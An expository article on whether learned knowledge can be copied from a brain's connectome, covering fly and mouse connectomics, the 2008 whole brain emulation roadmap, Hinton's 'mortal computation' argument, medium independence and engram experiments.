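# Copying a connectome: whether learned knowledge can be moved out of a brain, and what that means for whole brain emulation

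## What it would mean to copy a connectome

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system, usually with the number or size of those connections. Connectome copying means reproducing one individual's wiring and connection strengths in another medium, in practice a computer, so that the copy also has what the individual learned. No one has yet done this for any animal. But research groups have finished connectomes of worms and of whole fly brains, and models built from those maps reproduce a few real behaviours, so biologists can begin to test how much of an animal's knowledge such a map contains.

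The answer matters for uploading, which means emulating a particular person's brain on a computer. If the map of a brain contains what its owner learned, a scan of preserved tissue could in principle carry over that person's memories and skills. If the map contains only the wiring that all people share, the scan would produce at best a human brain with no past. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that set out the research programme, lists back-up copies of people and the economic effects of copyable brains among the reasons to study the subject. For AI, a copy that already had an adult's education would be far more valuable than a brain-like network that still had to learn. Some researchers also hope that AI systems built like human brains would be easier to align with human values (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).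 In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated that human brain emulation was a few decades away and that emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish was three to eight years away.

### Neurons, synapses and maps

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. In the textbook case, it adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike. The spike travels down a thin fibre to a synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron and others inhibit it. A synapse's strength, which modellers call its weight, is how strongly a signal there affects the receiving neuron. Strengths change with experience. Any lasting change that activity causes in synapses or neurons is called plasticity. The physical trace of a memory is called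 an engram.

To make a connectome, researchers stain a dead animal's nervous tissue with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the first version of the first complete adult fly map, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). The result fits in a table, or matrix, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A minus sign can mark inhibitory connections.

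The roundworm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. Its first map, from 1986, showed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reported 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one adult female fruit fly. The matrix for that brain has more than 19 billion entries, of which fewer than one in a thousand are nonzero. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a newer map of a male fly, which covers the nerve cord as well as the brain and has over 166,000 neurons. No one has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, or a whole human brain, which has about 86 billion. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with some 120,000 neurons. A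 human sample of about the same size contains some 16,000 identified cells, of which people had fully checked only 104 by the time of the 2025 report.

A complete map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but Mineault points out that it lacks the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect and the electrical properties of the individual cells. Electron microscopy also shows little of the molecules that strength depends on, such as the receptors on the receiving neuron. Modellers therefore estimate strength from the number or size of synapses, and much of the dispute over connectome copying is about whether those estimates are good enough.

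### A fly that likes sugar and a fly that fears a smell

When a hungry fruit fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the retractable mouthpart through which it drinks. It does this without having to learn, because the circuit behind the reflex is innate and develops in much the same form in every member of the species.

Flies can learn to avoid an odour. In the standard procedure, which Ueoka, Hiroi and colleagues (2017) describe in *Suppression of a single pair of mushroom body output neurons in Drosophila*, experimenters expose flies to one odour with an electric shock, then to a second odour without a shock, and afterwards let them choose between the two. Flies that have learned avoid the odour that came with the shock. The experimenter chooses which odour to pair with the shock, so the fly's genes could not specify which one to avoid.

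Biologists know roughly where this memory forms. Signals from about 50 odour channels spread over some 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, in a part of the brain called the mushroom body, and the Kenyon cells feed only 34 output neurons, according to *Selective suppression and recall of long-term memories in Drosophila*. Each odour activates a small share of the Kenyon cells. On the predominant account, which *Prior experience conditionally inhibits the expression of new learning in Drosophila* summarises, the shock triggers the release of dopamine, which weakens the synapses from the Kenyon cells for that odour to particular output neurons. *Activity of Defined Mushroom Body Output Neurons Underlies Learned Olfactory Behavior* proposes that the various outputs have opposing effects that cancel out in an untrained fly, so even a small change that weakens one of them could steer the whole animal.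 If all this is right, the memory consists of altered strengths at certain synapses, within a circuit that trained and untrained flies both have.

*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared three brain hemispheres from two flies to see how much of their wiring was the same. If a connection between two types of neuron had more than ten synapses in one hemisphere, it appeared in the other two more than 90 percent of the time. These strong connections made up only 16 percent of all connections but contained about 79 percent of all synapses. A connection with only one synapse in one fly had a 42 percent chance of appearing in a given hemisphere of the other.

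Differences between two flies' brains can come from chance in development and errors in mapping as well as from learning. Schlegel and colleagues estimate that a difference of 30 percent or less in the number of synapses may be only measurement noise. The most striking variation is in the Kenyon cells, of which one fly had 2,597 in its right hemisphere and the other had 1,917. Diet may be the reason, since a larva short of protein can grow more Kenyon cells of one type. In that case the fly's early life affected its wiring, but the effect is hardly a memory. So a map can accurately record one individual's wiring, including its chance differences, and still miss the faint changes that training made.

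This is why we can learn so little about the odour memory from success with the sugar reflex. One 2024 model built from a fly's map responds to simulated sugar with the activity that drives feeding, using identical settings for every neuron and a single constant to convert synapse counts into strengths. A map of nearly any other healthy fly should have worked as well. The result is good evidence that the map captures the species' wiring, but it would be the same if the map had lost every trace of that particular fly's experience. The correct response to the learned odour depends on the individual fly. A model of the trained fly has to avoid the odour that was paired with shock, while a model of its untrained sister has to be indifferent to it, and only something preserved from the individual brain can account for the difference. The first worm map could not have passed such a test even in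 principle, because its makers assembled it from sections of five different animals.

### Storing, copying and merging

Discussions of the subject tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence.

The storage claim is that a map can hold knowledge outside the brain. If this is true, a map of the trained fly's dead brain tissue would still differ from a map of an untrained fly's in a way that shows which odour came with the shock. Working out the odour from the map alone is called memory decoding. The claim would fail if training changed only things the microscope does not show, such as the number of receptors at a synapse whose visible size stays the same.

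To count as a copy, a model run from the map has to avoid the odour without being taught to. This could fail even if the map contains the memory. A weakened synapse might appear in the images as a slightly smaller one, and an expert might learn to recognise it, but nobody might know how to convert size into strength accurately enough for thousands of simulated neurons to behave as the real ones did. Missing delays or cell properties could also disrupt the activity of the whole network, so that the memory is present but doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

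Merging means combining what two brains learned. Suppose a second fly has learned to avoid a different odour, and working copies of both flies exist. Averaging the two matrices to get a single model that avoids both odours would mix strengths that belong to unrelated odours. This is because the odour channels connect to the Kenyon cells largely at random, so the cells that respond to an odour in one fly have no fixed counterparts in the other, and the two flies have different numbers of Kenyon cells. Even perfect copies of two brains might therefore be impossible to merge by any simple method, so a failure to merge them would not be evidence against the copies.

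### Emulation and simulation

"Simulation" and "emulation" can both refer to a computer model of a brain, and many writers use them interchangeably, but Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish them sharply. A simulation matches the original's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal processes behind them. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the person's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely generate a false one. An emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

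The definition of emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, who also state it mathematically. Let a brain's state change according to *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and let its output be *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model has its own state *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G*. The model is a simulation if its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance. It is also an emulation if *F* is the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model can't be expected to match a brain exactly, because even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny initial differences grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise level.

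A programmer could write one line of code that turns a virtual fly away from the odour paired with shock. That program would simulate the trained fly but contain no engram. An emulation would turn away because the same synapses were weak in the model as in the animal.

How much biology a model must include to count as a whole brain emulation is partly a matter of convention. Zanichelli and colleagues say "whole brain" only of models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons. They treat accuracy separately, so a poor model can still qualify as an emulation. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a lay companion to their report, Schons sets a demanding minimum for a biologically faithful emulation that includes a verified wiring diagram, several interacting chemical signalling systems, a virtual body, and synapses that grow and disappear as they do in life. The last requirement excludes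 a frozen model, whose synaptic strengths never change. A frozen model of the trained fly might still avoid the odour, which would be enough to show that something the fly had learned had been copied, but the model could never learn that the odour had become harmless.

### The 2008 roadmap

The research programme took its present form at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where the Future of Humanity Institute brought together specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into the roadmap a year later. Their plan is to scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a large enough computer.

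*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* proposes that people could emulate a brain without a theory of how it thinks. They would need only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Intelligence would emerge from the running model whether or not its makers understood it. The roadmap accepts that some understanding is indispensable, because without it no one would know which data to collect or how to test the result. Critics dispute how much this concession weakens the proposal.

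Two of the roadmap's grades of success correspond closely to the two flies. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species, including the capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other and retains most of its memories and skills. People who knew the original animal should be able to recognise the emulation.

The roadmap treats the required level of detail as a separate question, using a scale of eleven levels that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop.

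| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them, common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Neurons or groups of neurons, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Also individual firing and the changing states of synapses |
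| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Also proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also the way proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also their arrangement inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | Also the positions of molecules |
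| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain requires at least level 4, and that capturing everything the cells compute probably requires level 6 or deeper. A list of synapse counts falls short of level 4 because it lacks the neurons' firing properties and the states of the synapses. On the predominant account, the fly's odour memory is stored in those synaptic states.

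The whole scale depends on an assumption that the roadmap calls scale separation, which is that below some level, the details stop mattering to what happens above. Computers have this property, so software can emulate an old machine by keeping track of its bits, without modelling the currents in its transistors. By contrast, no one can predict the large-scale motion of a turbulent fluid without following the small eddies too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain turned out to be like the turbulent fluid. For the trained fly, the question is whether a few numbers per synapse are enough to make a model avoid the right odour, or whether the model also needs the chemistry inside the synapse, which today's connectomes do not record.

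## Arguments on whether knowledge can be separated from the brain that learned it

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, doubts that a brain's knowledge can be separated from the brain the way software can be separated from a computer. He calls what brains do "mortal computation" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. If he is right, even a perfect list of a dead person's synaptic strengths might be useless.

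### Hinton's argument

Engineers build digital computers so that every machine of a given type carries out the same instructions in the same way. A program or a neural network's learned weights therefore work equally well on any of them. Hinton points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this uniformity requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy.

A machine that learns could work without uniform components. An engineer could build one from cheap analog components, which work with continuously varying quantities such as voltages and each respond a little differently. A suitable learning procedure could adjust the weights of the connections until the machine gave the right answers, even if nobody knew exactly how each component responds. The resulting weights would compensate for the faults of those particular components and exploit their peculiarities.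 The same weights would be wrong for another machine whose components had different peculiarities. Hinton introduced the idea in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), where he wrote that such weights "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes the two kinds of peculiarity Hinton had in mind, unknown variations in connectivity and differences in how individual components respond to their input.

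Hinton takes the brain to be a machine of this kind. His premise that no two brains are alike is plausible, since even two fruit flies differ by hundreds of Kenyon cells. A person therefore can't transfer synaptic strengths to someone else, because the other brain has no matching synapses. The learner has to listen or watch instead, and adjust their own synapses until they can produce similar answers. Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process". AI researchers use a similar procedure, called distillation, to train one network to imitate another.

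He also puts numbers on the difference. In talks, he estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identical digital models can share far more. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he describes many copies of one model, each of which studies different data and works out how it would change its weights. All the copies then adopt the average change. If the model has a trillion connections, they exchange on the order of a trillion bits. Ten billion sentences would carry the same amount, and a teacher who spoke one every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say them. The comparison flatters the machines, because many of the bits in a weight change are redundant and a sentence builds on what the listener already knows. But even if only one bit in a thousand were useful,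 the teacher would still need ten million sentences. (The averaging works because the models start out identical, which two brains never do.)

Hinton's main conclusion is about AI. He wrote in the abstract of a Cambridge lecture that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, 2023). Two years later, according to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he called digital minds immortal because they can survive the destruction of their hardware if someone has stored the connection strengths.

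Hinton has apparently applied the argument to uploading as well. A pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, the gears to ascension (2023), reports in *Hinton* that Hinton opened one talk by claiming that mortal computation rules out brain uploads. The contributor takes him to have meant only that no one could make an exact copy of a brain that uses its own errors as part of its normal operation. A copy that behaved like the original might still be possible.

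### A neuron with a different threshold

A single model neuron can illustrate what the argument does and doesn't rule out. Suppose it has two inputs, each of which adds 0.6 when active, and it fires if the total reaches a threshold of 1. One active input isn't enough, but two add up to 1.2, so the neuron has in effect learned to respond only when both inputs are active together.

A neuron with the same weights but a threshold of 1.5 still receives a total of 1.2, so it never fires, and the knowledge is lost even though every weight is correct.

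In software, the threshold is a number that a programmer can copy along with the weights to reproduce the original behaviour. Someone who knew both thresholds could instead make the second neuron work by multiplying each weight by 1.5. One input would then add 0.9, too little to make it fire, and two would add 1.8, which is enough.

Hinton's argument counts against moving weights unchanged from one brain to another, but it counts against a software copy only if nobody can measure or model the neurons' own properties. Of the two kinds of variation he mentions, a connectome already records variation in connectivity, but today's maps mostly lack variation in how individual cells respond.

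In this example, any threshold above 0.6 and no higher than 1.2 gives the right behaviour. The modeller might therefore be able to use an average for that type of neuron instead of measuring this one, but a guess of 1.3 would silence the neuron. Real neurons can have thousands of inputs, and the margins might be much narrower if learning depends on every physical quirk of the brain. Errors can also build up as signals pass from cell to cell. Only experiments can show how wide the margins are in a real brain.

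The gears to ascension suggests dealing with small errors by scanning the original, building an imperfect copy, and then training the copy to imitate the original's behaviour, and expects this to work better than imitation alone. No one has tried it on a brain. It would be much easier with a living original than with preserved tissue, because a dead person can't answer new questions. The training would have to rely on recordings, letters and other traces of what the person did, which could help correct the copy's general manner but not a memory the person never expressed.

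Kleiner separates two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. On the "epistemic" reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know, so better measurement would make it copyable. On the "ontic" reading, the hardware isn't bound by some of the constraints on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, so even complete measurements might not be enough to write an equivalent program.

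Kleiner also gives a proof that if consciousness is a computation, it is a mortal one. He defines a computation as immortal if it consists of steps from some fixed set of reference operations, such as the instructions built into a computer chip. He assumes that anything performing an immortal computation must be able to perform those reference operations. Many animals can't, because nobody can program them. Kleiner concludes that if such an animal is conscious, its consciousness can't be an immortal computation, and therefore can't be a Turing computation.

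Kleiner's argument depends mostly on its assumption about reference operations. Neither a worm nor the model neuron can run a chip's instructions, so by the same reasoning the neuron's response to two inputs would be mortal, even though one line of code reproduces it. Kleiner distinguishes a computation from the mathematical function it computes, so he could reply that the neuron and the code reach the same result by different computations. But then a computation can be mortal even if its behaviour is easy to reproduce. He also leaves open whether immortal computations could realise a mortal one. So whatever his proof shows about consciousness, it doesn't show that a digital copy would lack the original's knowledge.

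### Does the medium matter?

*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) argues that a brain saves energy by tying its knowledge closely to its hardware. A conventional computer keeps a neural network's weights in memory and moves them to a processor whenever it needs them. If the memory is on a separate chip, moving the data takes nearly 100 times as much power as doing arithmetic on it. A brain avoids most of this energy use because a connection's strength takes effect at the same synapse that stores it.

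This explains why a brain would store and process information in the same place, but not why the result should be impossible to copy. As the gears to ascension notes, a chip that computes inside its memory would get the same savings. Its makers could still design it to have readable weights.

Ororbia and Friston also defend a broader version of mortal computation, in which thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. They draw on the theory of embodied cognition, which holds that an organism's body shapes and limits its mental activity. If they are right, some of a person's skills might not work in a copy with a different body. For example, someone who has learned to throw a ball has synapses adjusted to the length and weight of their arm. But as with the threshold, a modeller could deal with this by including the arm in the model.

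Philosophers discuss the same problem under the name "medium independence". John Haugeland, who introduced the term in 1985, applied it to systems whose identity doesn't depend on what they are made of. A Morse code operator, for example, can send the same message with flashes of light, sounds or marks on paper, because only the difference between short and long matters.

Gualtiero Piccinini argues that the brain's computations are medium independent. Chirimuuta sets out his reasons in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, a 2026 paper that takes the opposite side. A mousetrap can be made in many ways but has to be able to hold a mouse, whereas a computation needs only a material with enough distinct states that affect one another in the right way. Piccinini thinks that spikes meet this description. He also points to the success of artificial neural networks as models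 of the visual system, which suggests that the same or similar computations can run in silicon.

Chirimuuta objects that spikes are only part of how neurons communicate. When a spike reaches a chemical synapse, it causes the release of molecules whose effects depend on the shapes of particular proteins. Zoe Drayson replies that this objection misunderstands the claim. She accepts that the properties of brain tissue affect how it carries out a computation, but argues that the computation is a formal structure that other materials could implement.

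To Chirimuuta, a defence of this kind leaves medium independence an empty claim. We can describe anything in the abstract, and it doesn't help to know that a description could run on other hardware if the hardware would be a data centre the size of Asia. Chirimuuta therefore proposes a more practical test. A system is *practically* medium independent if it has a formal description that meets two conditions:

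1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, using resources that they can reasonably expect to have.
2. The description is rich enough to account for all of the system's known functional capacities.

Current artificial neural networks meet the first condition but not the second. For example, they leave out the chemistry that plasticity depends on, and they learn at very different rates from animals. A model of every relevant molecule might meet the second condition, but Chirimuuta thinks it would take far too much computing power to run.

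Chirimuuta expects no happy medium because of how brains evolved. A person signalling with a forearm could use just two positions, up and down, so that each signal carries one bit. Using every angle that an observer can tell apart would let each signal carry much more, although it would also be easier to misread. This richer code depends on how the arm moves, so it would be harder to transfer to, say, a candle. Brains take a lot of resources to grow and run, so natural selection should have favoured efficient codes that use as many properties of living cells as possible. If so, any description simple enough to run on a computer with modest computing power would leave out something that the brain uses.

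This is a good reason to expect that details matter, but it doesn't establish how many of them a copy needs. A device can depend on its physical properties and still have a simple description. Chirimuuta accepts that most analog computers are practically medium independent, and gives the example of a machine that calculates integrals with a rotating metal disc. The machine relies on the disc's physical properties, but a rigid plastic disc would work too. Something similar could be true of a synapse, if a few numbers can describe what its thousands of molecules do together.

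A copy also doesn't have to be as energy-efficient as a brain. Chirimuuta cites an estimate that the brain runs on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster uses about 2 megawatts, or more than 100,000 times as much. No brain could have evolved to use that much power, but people already run computers that do. Whether it would be enough depends on how much chemistry the model must include, and Chirimuuta acknowledges that someone still needs to estimate this. A footnote to the paper mentions a 2018 model of part of the visual cortex, an extremely simplified version of which performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

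The second condition also requires more than connectome copying does. A frozen model of the trained fly could omit the chemistry of plasticity, except where that chemistry also affects the current strength of a synapse. The objection is much more serious for a copy that is meant to keep learning.

### How large a stored map would be

If a few numbers per synapse are enough, the size of a file holding a human connectome can be estimated. Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), a profile of Hinton, puts the number at a hundred trillion or more. The calculation below assumes 170 trillion.

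The simplest format is a list for each neuron, with one entry for every synapse it makes onto another cell. Each entry must identify the receiving neuron and give the strength of the synapse. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36 bits.

The figure for strength comes from a study of rat brain tissue, *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (Bartol and colleagues, 2015). The researchers looked for places in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, where one neuron's fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses would have had much the same history of activity, so any difference in size between them indicates how precisely the brain controls synaptic size. The pairs were nearly identical. From this, the researchers calculated that synapses there come in at least 26 distinguishable sizes,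 which is equivalent to 4.7 bits each. With 5 bits for strength, the total is:

170 × 10¹² synapses × (36 + 5) bits ≈ 7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 0.9 petabytes

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so the map would fit on 44 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. By the same method, the 54.5 million synapses of the adult fly brain would take up about 150 megabytes.

Nearly nine tenths of the human total is for recording which neurons connect to each other. The strengths would take only about 0.1 petabytes. Compression could shrink the connection data considerably, because neurons connect mostly to others nearby, and identifying a nearby neuron takes fewer bits than identifying one among all 86 billion. The 5-bit figure for strength comes from a small piece of one region in one species, and it assumes that a synapse's size is a good guide to its strength.

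Besides the cell properties and synaptic delays that today's maps lack, the estimate leaves out other things that a working model might need:

- whether each synapse excites or inhibits
- direct electrical connections between neurons
- chemical signals that spread beyond a single synapse
- the rules by which strengths change
- any memories stored outside synapses

It also excludes the raw microscope images, which would take up far more space than the map.

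Properties of whole neurons would add very little to the file. Ten extra 32-bit numbers for every neuron come to about 3.4 terabytes, less than half a percent of the total. The thresholds at the centre of Hinton's argument would therefore take little space to store, if anyone could measure them. Ten extra numbers for every synapse would add 6.8 petabytes and make the file almost nine times as large. A modern data centre could easily hold that, but researchers would have to obtain 1.7 quadrillion additional values, most of which electron microscopy can't currently provide.

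## What learning changes in brain tissue

During some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, yet the patient wakes up with old memories intact. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, take this as evidence that long-term memories depend on fairly stable structures and can survive without continuous activity. This is encouraging for connectome copying, because a map of dead tissue can record structure but not activity. But it leaves open which structures matter and whether today's maps include them.

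### The case for synapses

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when neurons are active together, the connections between them grow stronger, so that activity in a few of them can later reactivate the whole group. Physiologists have since found a process that fits his proposal, called long-term potentiation. Stimulating a pathway in the brain at high frequency can strengthen its synapses for hours, and in some experiments for up to a year.

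The best-studied form of potentiation depends on a receptor called NMDA, whose channel opens only if a chemical signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already excited. Calcium then flows in and sets off reactions that add another type of receptor, called AMPA, to the synapse, so the next signal has a larger effect. Inactive synapses on the same neuron don't change. Most synapses that strengthen this way sit on spines, tiny protrusions from the branches where a neuron receives its inputs. Spines tend to grow when their synapses strengthen and shrink when they weaken, so anatomists treat spine size as a guide to synaptic strength.

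Proving that memories are stored as changes in synaptic strength takes more than a correlation between potentiation and learning. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews four kinds of evidence that would support the claim. Learning should change synaptic strengths, preventing the changes should prevent learning, reversing them should erase the memory, and producing them in an untrained animal should create it. By far the most evidence comes from experiments that prevent the changes, and very little comes from attempts to create a memory.

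The erasure experiments are the most informative about the content of memories. In one, researchers used light to shrink the spines that had grown while mice learned a movement task, and the mice lost the skill. In another, two fear memories shared many neurons in the amygdala, a region important for fear. Researchers weakened the synapses that belonged to one memory, which impaired that memory but not the other, so the difference between the two probably lay in the synapses.

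### Finding the cells that took part

To control a memory, researchers first have to find its cells. Strongly active neurons switch on certain genes, including Fos, within minutes. Researchers can engineer mice so that any neuron that switches on Fos during a chosen period also starts making a chosen protein. If that protein is a channel that opens in response to light, researchers can later make the same neurons fire by sending light through an optical fibre in the brain.

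*Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) describes the main results, many of which come from a task called contextual fear conditioning. A mouse explores a box and receives shocks to its feet. If it remembers, it freezes when it returns to the box. Tonegawa's group tagged neurons that were active during this training in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, so that light could reactivate them. The group then put the mice in a different box, where they had never been shocked. The mice froze when light reactivated the tagged neurons.

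Josselyn's group made a small, random set of amygdala neurons more excitable before mice learned to fear a tone, which made those neurons more likely to become part of the memory. After training, they killed those neurons, and the mice no longer froze at the tone, though they could still learn a new fear. Killing a similar number of other neurons did not have this effect. Other groups have temporarily blocked recall by silencing tagged cells.

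Fos tagging marks neurons that were active at any point over minutes or hours. Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, used a faster method, in which a neuron is tagged only if blue light reaches it while its calcium level is high. This let them tag cells in the hippocampal area CA1 during one of four parts of the training: before the first shock, during shocks, while the mouse froze, or while it moved about afterwards. The next day, in a neutral box, mice froze only if light activated the "shock" or "freezing" cells. Silencing either group in the original box reduced freezing.

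Cells tagged before the first shock had neither effect, although the mice were learning what the box was like then. Silencing CA1 during that period did impair the memory. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the shock may have changed which cells represented the box.

These experiments show that particular cells are necessary for recalling a memory, and that activating them can be enough to trigger it. The cells are sparse and widely scattered. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports finding cells tagged for a single fear memory in many regions. A scan of one small area would therefore capture only part of even a simple memory.

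### Why forced recall doesn't reveal the code

An experimenter can force a mouse to recall a box without knowing how its brain represents boxes. The mouse's brain activity during training determines which cells get the tag, and the rest of its brain turns the forced activity into behaviour. Someone decoding a memory from a map would have neither a tag marking the cells nor a living brain to produce behaviour from their activity.

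The experiments also can't show which part of a neuron stores a memory, because killing the neuron removes its synapses, its ion channels and the chemical marks on its DNA together, and stimulating it makes use of all of them. A mouse's freezing reveals little about what it remembers, because it may freeze in much the same way whatever frightened it. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration*, a 2026 review, notes that the term "engram cell" has no universally accepted definition and that most studies rely on tags driven by genes like Fos.

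One result seems to support wiring in particular. Ryan, Tonegawa and colleagues trained mice to fear a box, then immediately gave them a drug that blocks protein synthesis. The next day the mice hardly froze in the box, and their tagged cells lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines that training normally produces. But when light activated the tagged cells, the mice froze, even eight days after training. A similar experiment in *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* revived a fear that mice had learned at 17 days old and apparently forgotten by adulthood.

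In the drugged mice, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus still connected preferentially to tagged cells in CA3, the next area of the hippocampus. In their contribution to *What is memory?* (Poo, Pignatelli and colleagues, 2016), Pignatelli, Ryan and Tonegawa infer that the pattern of connections holds a memory's specific content, while synaptic strength determines how easily the animal can retrieve it.

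If so, a list of connections might contain the memory even without accurate strengths. However, Abraham and colleagues point out that nobody knows how completely the drug blocked protein synthesis, or whether it spared strengthened synapses elsewhere in the circuit. The researchers also tested connections functionally, by recording electrical responses. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest that learning might create such a connection by adding AMPA receptors to a synapse that had none. In that case, the synapse would have existed before learning, and a wiring diagram might look the same afterward.

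### A fear memory under the electron microscope

*Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study so far of the wiring of tagged cells. It covers the connections from CA3 to CA1, which are important for this kind of learning.

A week before training, the researchers injected both areas with a virus carrying the gene for an enzyme that produces a dark stain visible in an electron microscope. Neurons made the enzyme only if they had recently switched on Fos and the mouse had received the drug trimethoprim. The researchers gave the drug 30 minutes after the shocks. About 9 percent of the main excitatory cells in the two areas were labeled, compared with 2.5 percent in mice that got the drug without training. The label was permanent, so they could wait a week before examining the tissue.

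They then used a microscope that photographs the face of a tissue block, shaves off 60 nanometres and photographs the new face. Each stack of images covered about 110,000 cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube less than a twentieth of a millimetre on each side, and contained some 200,000 synapses. They mainly compared labelled and unlabelled cells in three mice that had received shocks. To separate the effects of fear learning from those of activity alone, they also examined two mice that had explored the same new environment without shocks.

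Labelled CA3 cells had not formed the extra connections with labelled CA1 cells that Hebb's account predicts. About 85 percent of the contacts from labelled axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, went to unlabelled cells, and the proportion for unlabelled axons was similar. Labelled CA1 cells also had no more spines than their neighbours, and labelled axons had no more boutons, the swellings where an axon makes its synapses.

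The clearest wiring difference was how many spines each bouton contacted. Most boutons contact one, but some contact several, usually on different branches. These multisynaptic boutons were about 1.6 times as common on labelled axons as on unlabelled ones. About 26 percent of those on labelled axons contacted more than two spines, compared with 11 percent on unlabelled axons. Labelled axons contacted about 19 percent more spines per bouton.

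Labelled axons also had larger synapses. The median spine they touched was about 1.3 times as large as the median spine touched by unlabelled axons, and their median bouton was 1.8 to 1.9 times as large. Whether the receiving cell had a label made almost no difference, which again doesn't fit Hebb's rule. Boutons on labelled axons had larger mitochondria, which supply energy, and more contact with astrocytes, cells that support neurons. In the mice that received no shocks, labelled axons had neither the extra multisynaptic boutons nor the larger synapses.

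These are differences between groups of synapses, and they would be hard to use for decoding. The published figures allow a rough calculation. The sizes follow roughly lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. If *m* is the median of a group and *σ* the spread of its logarithms, the chance that a randomly chosen synapse from group 1 is larger than one from group 2 is

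P = Φ( ln(*m*₁/*m*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For spines on unlabelled cells, the medians are in the ratio 3.2 to 2.4 and the spreads are 0.71 and 0.78, which gives 61 percent. For boutons it is 70 percent. A coin toss would give 50 percent, so the size of one synapse is weak evidence about whether its axon took part in the learning.

Averaging over many boutons on the same axon should work much better, but it requires larger volumes, which are starting to appear. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* mentions a recent reconstruction of CA1 whose dimensions make it about 1,300 times the size of one of Uytiepo's stacks.

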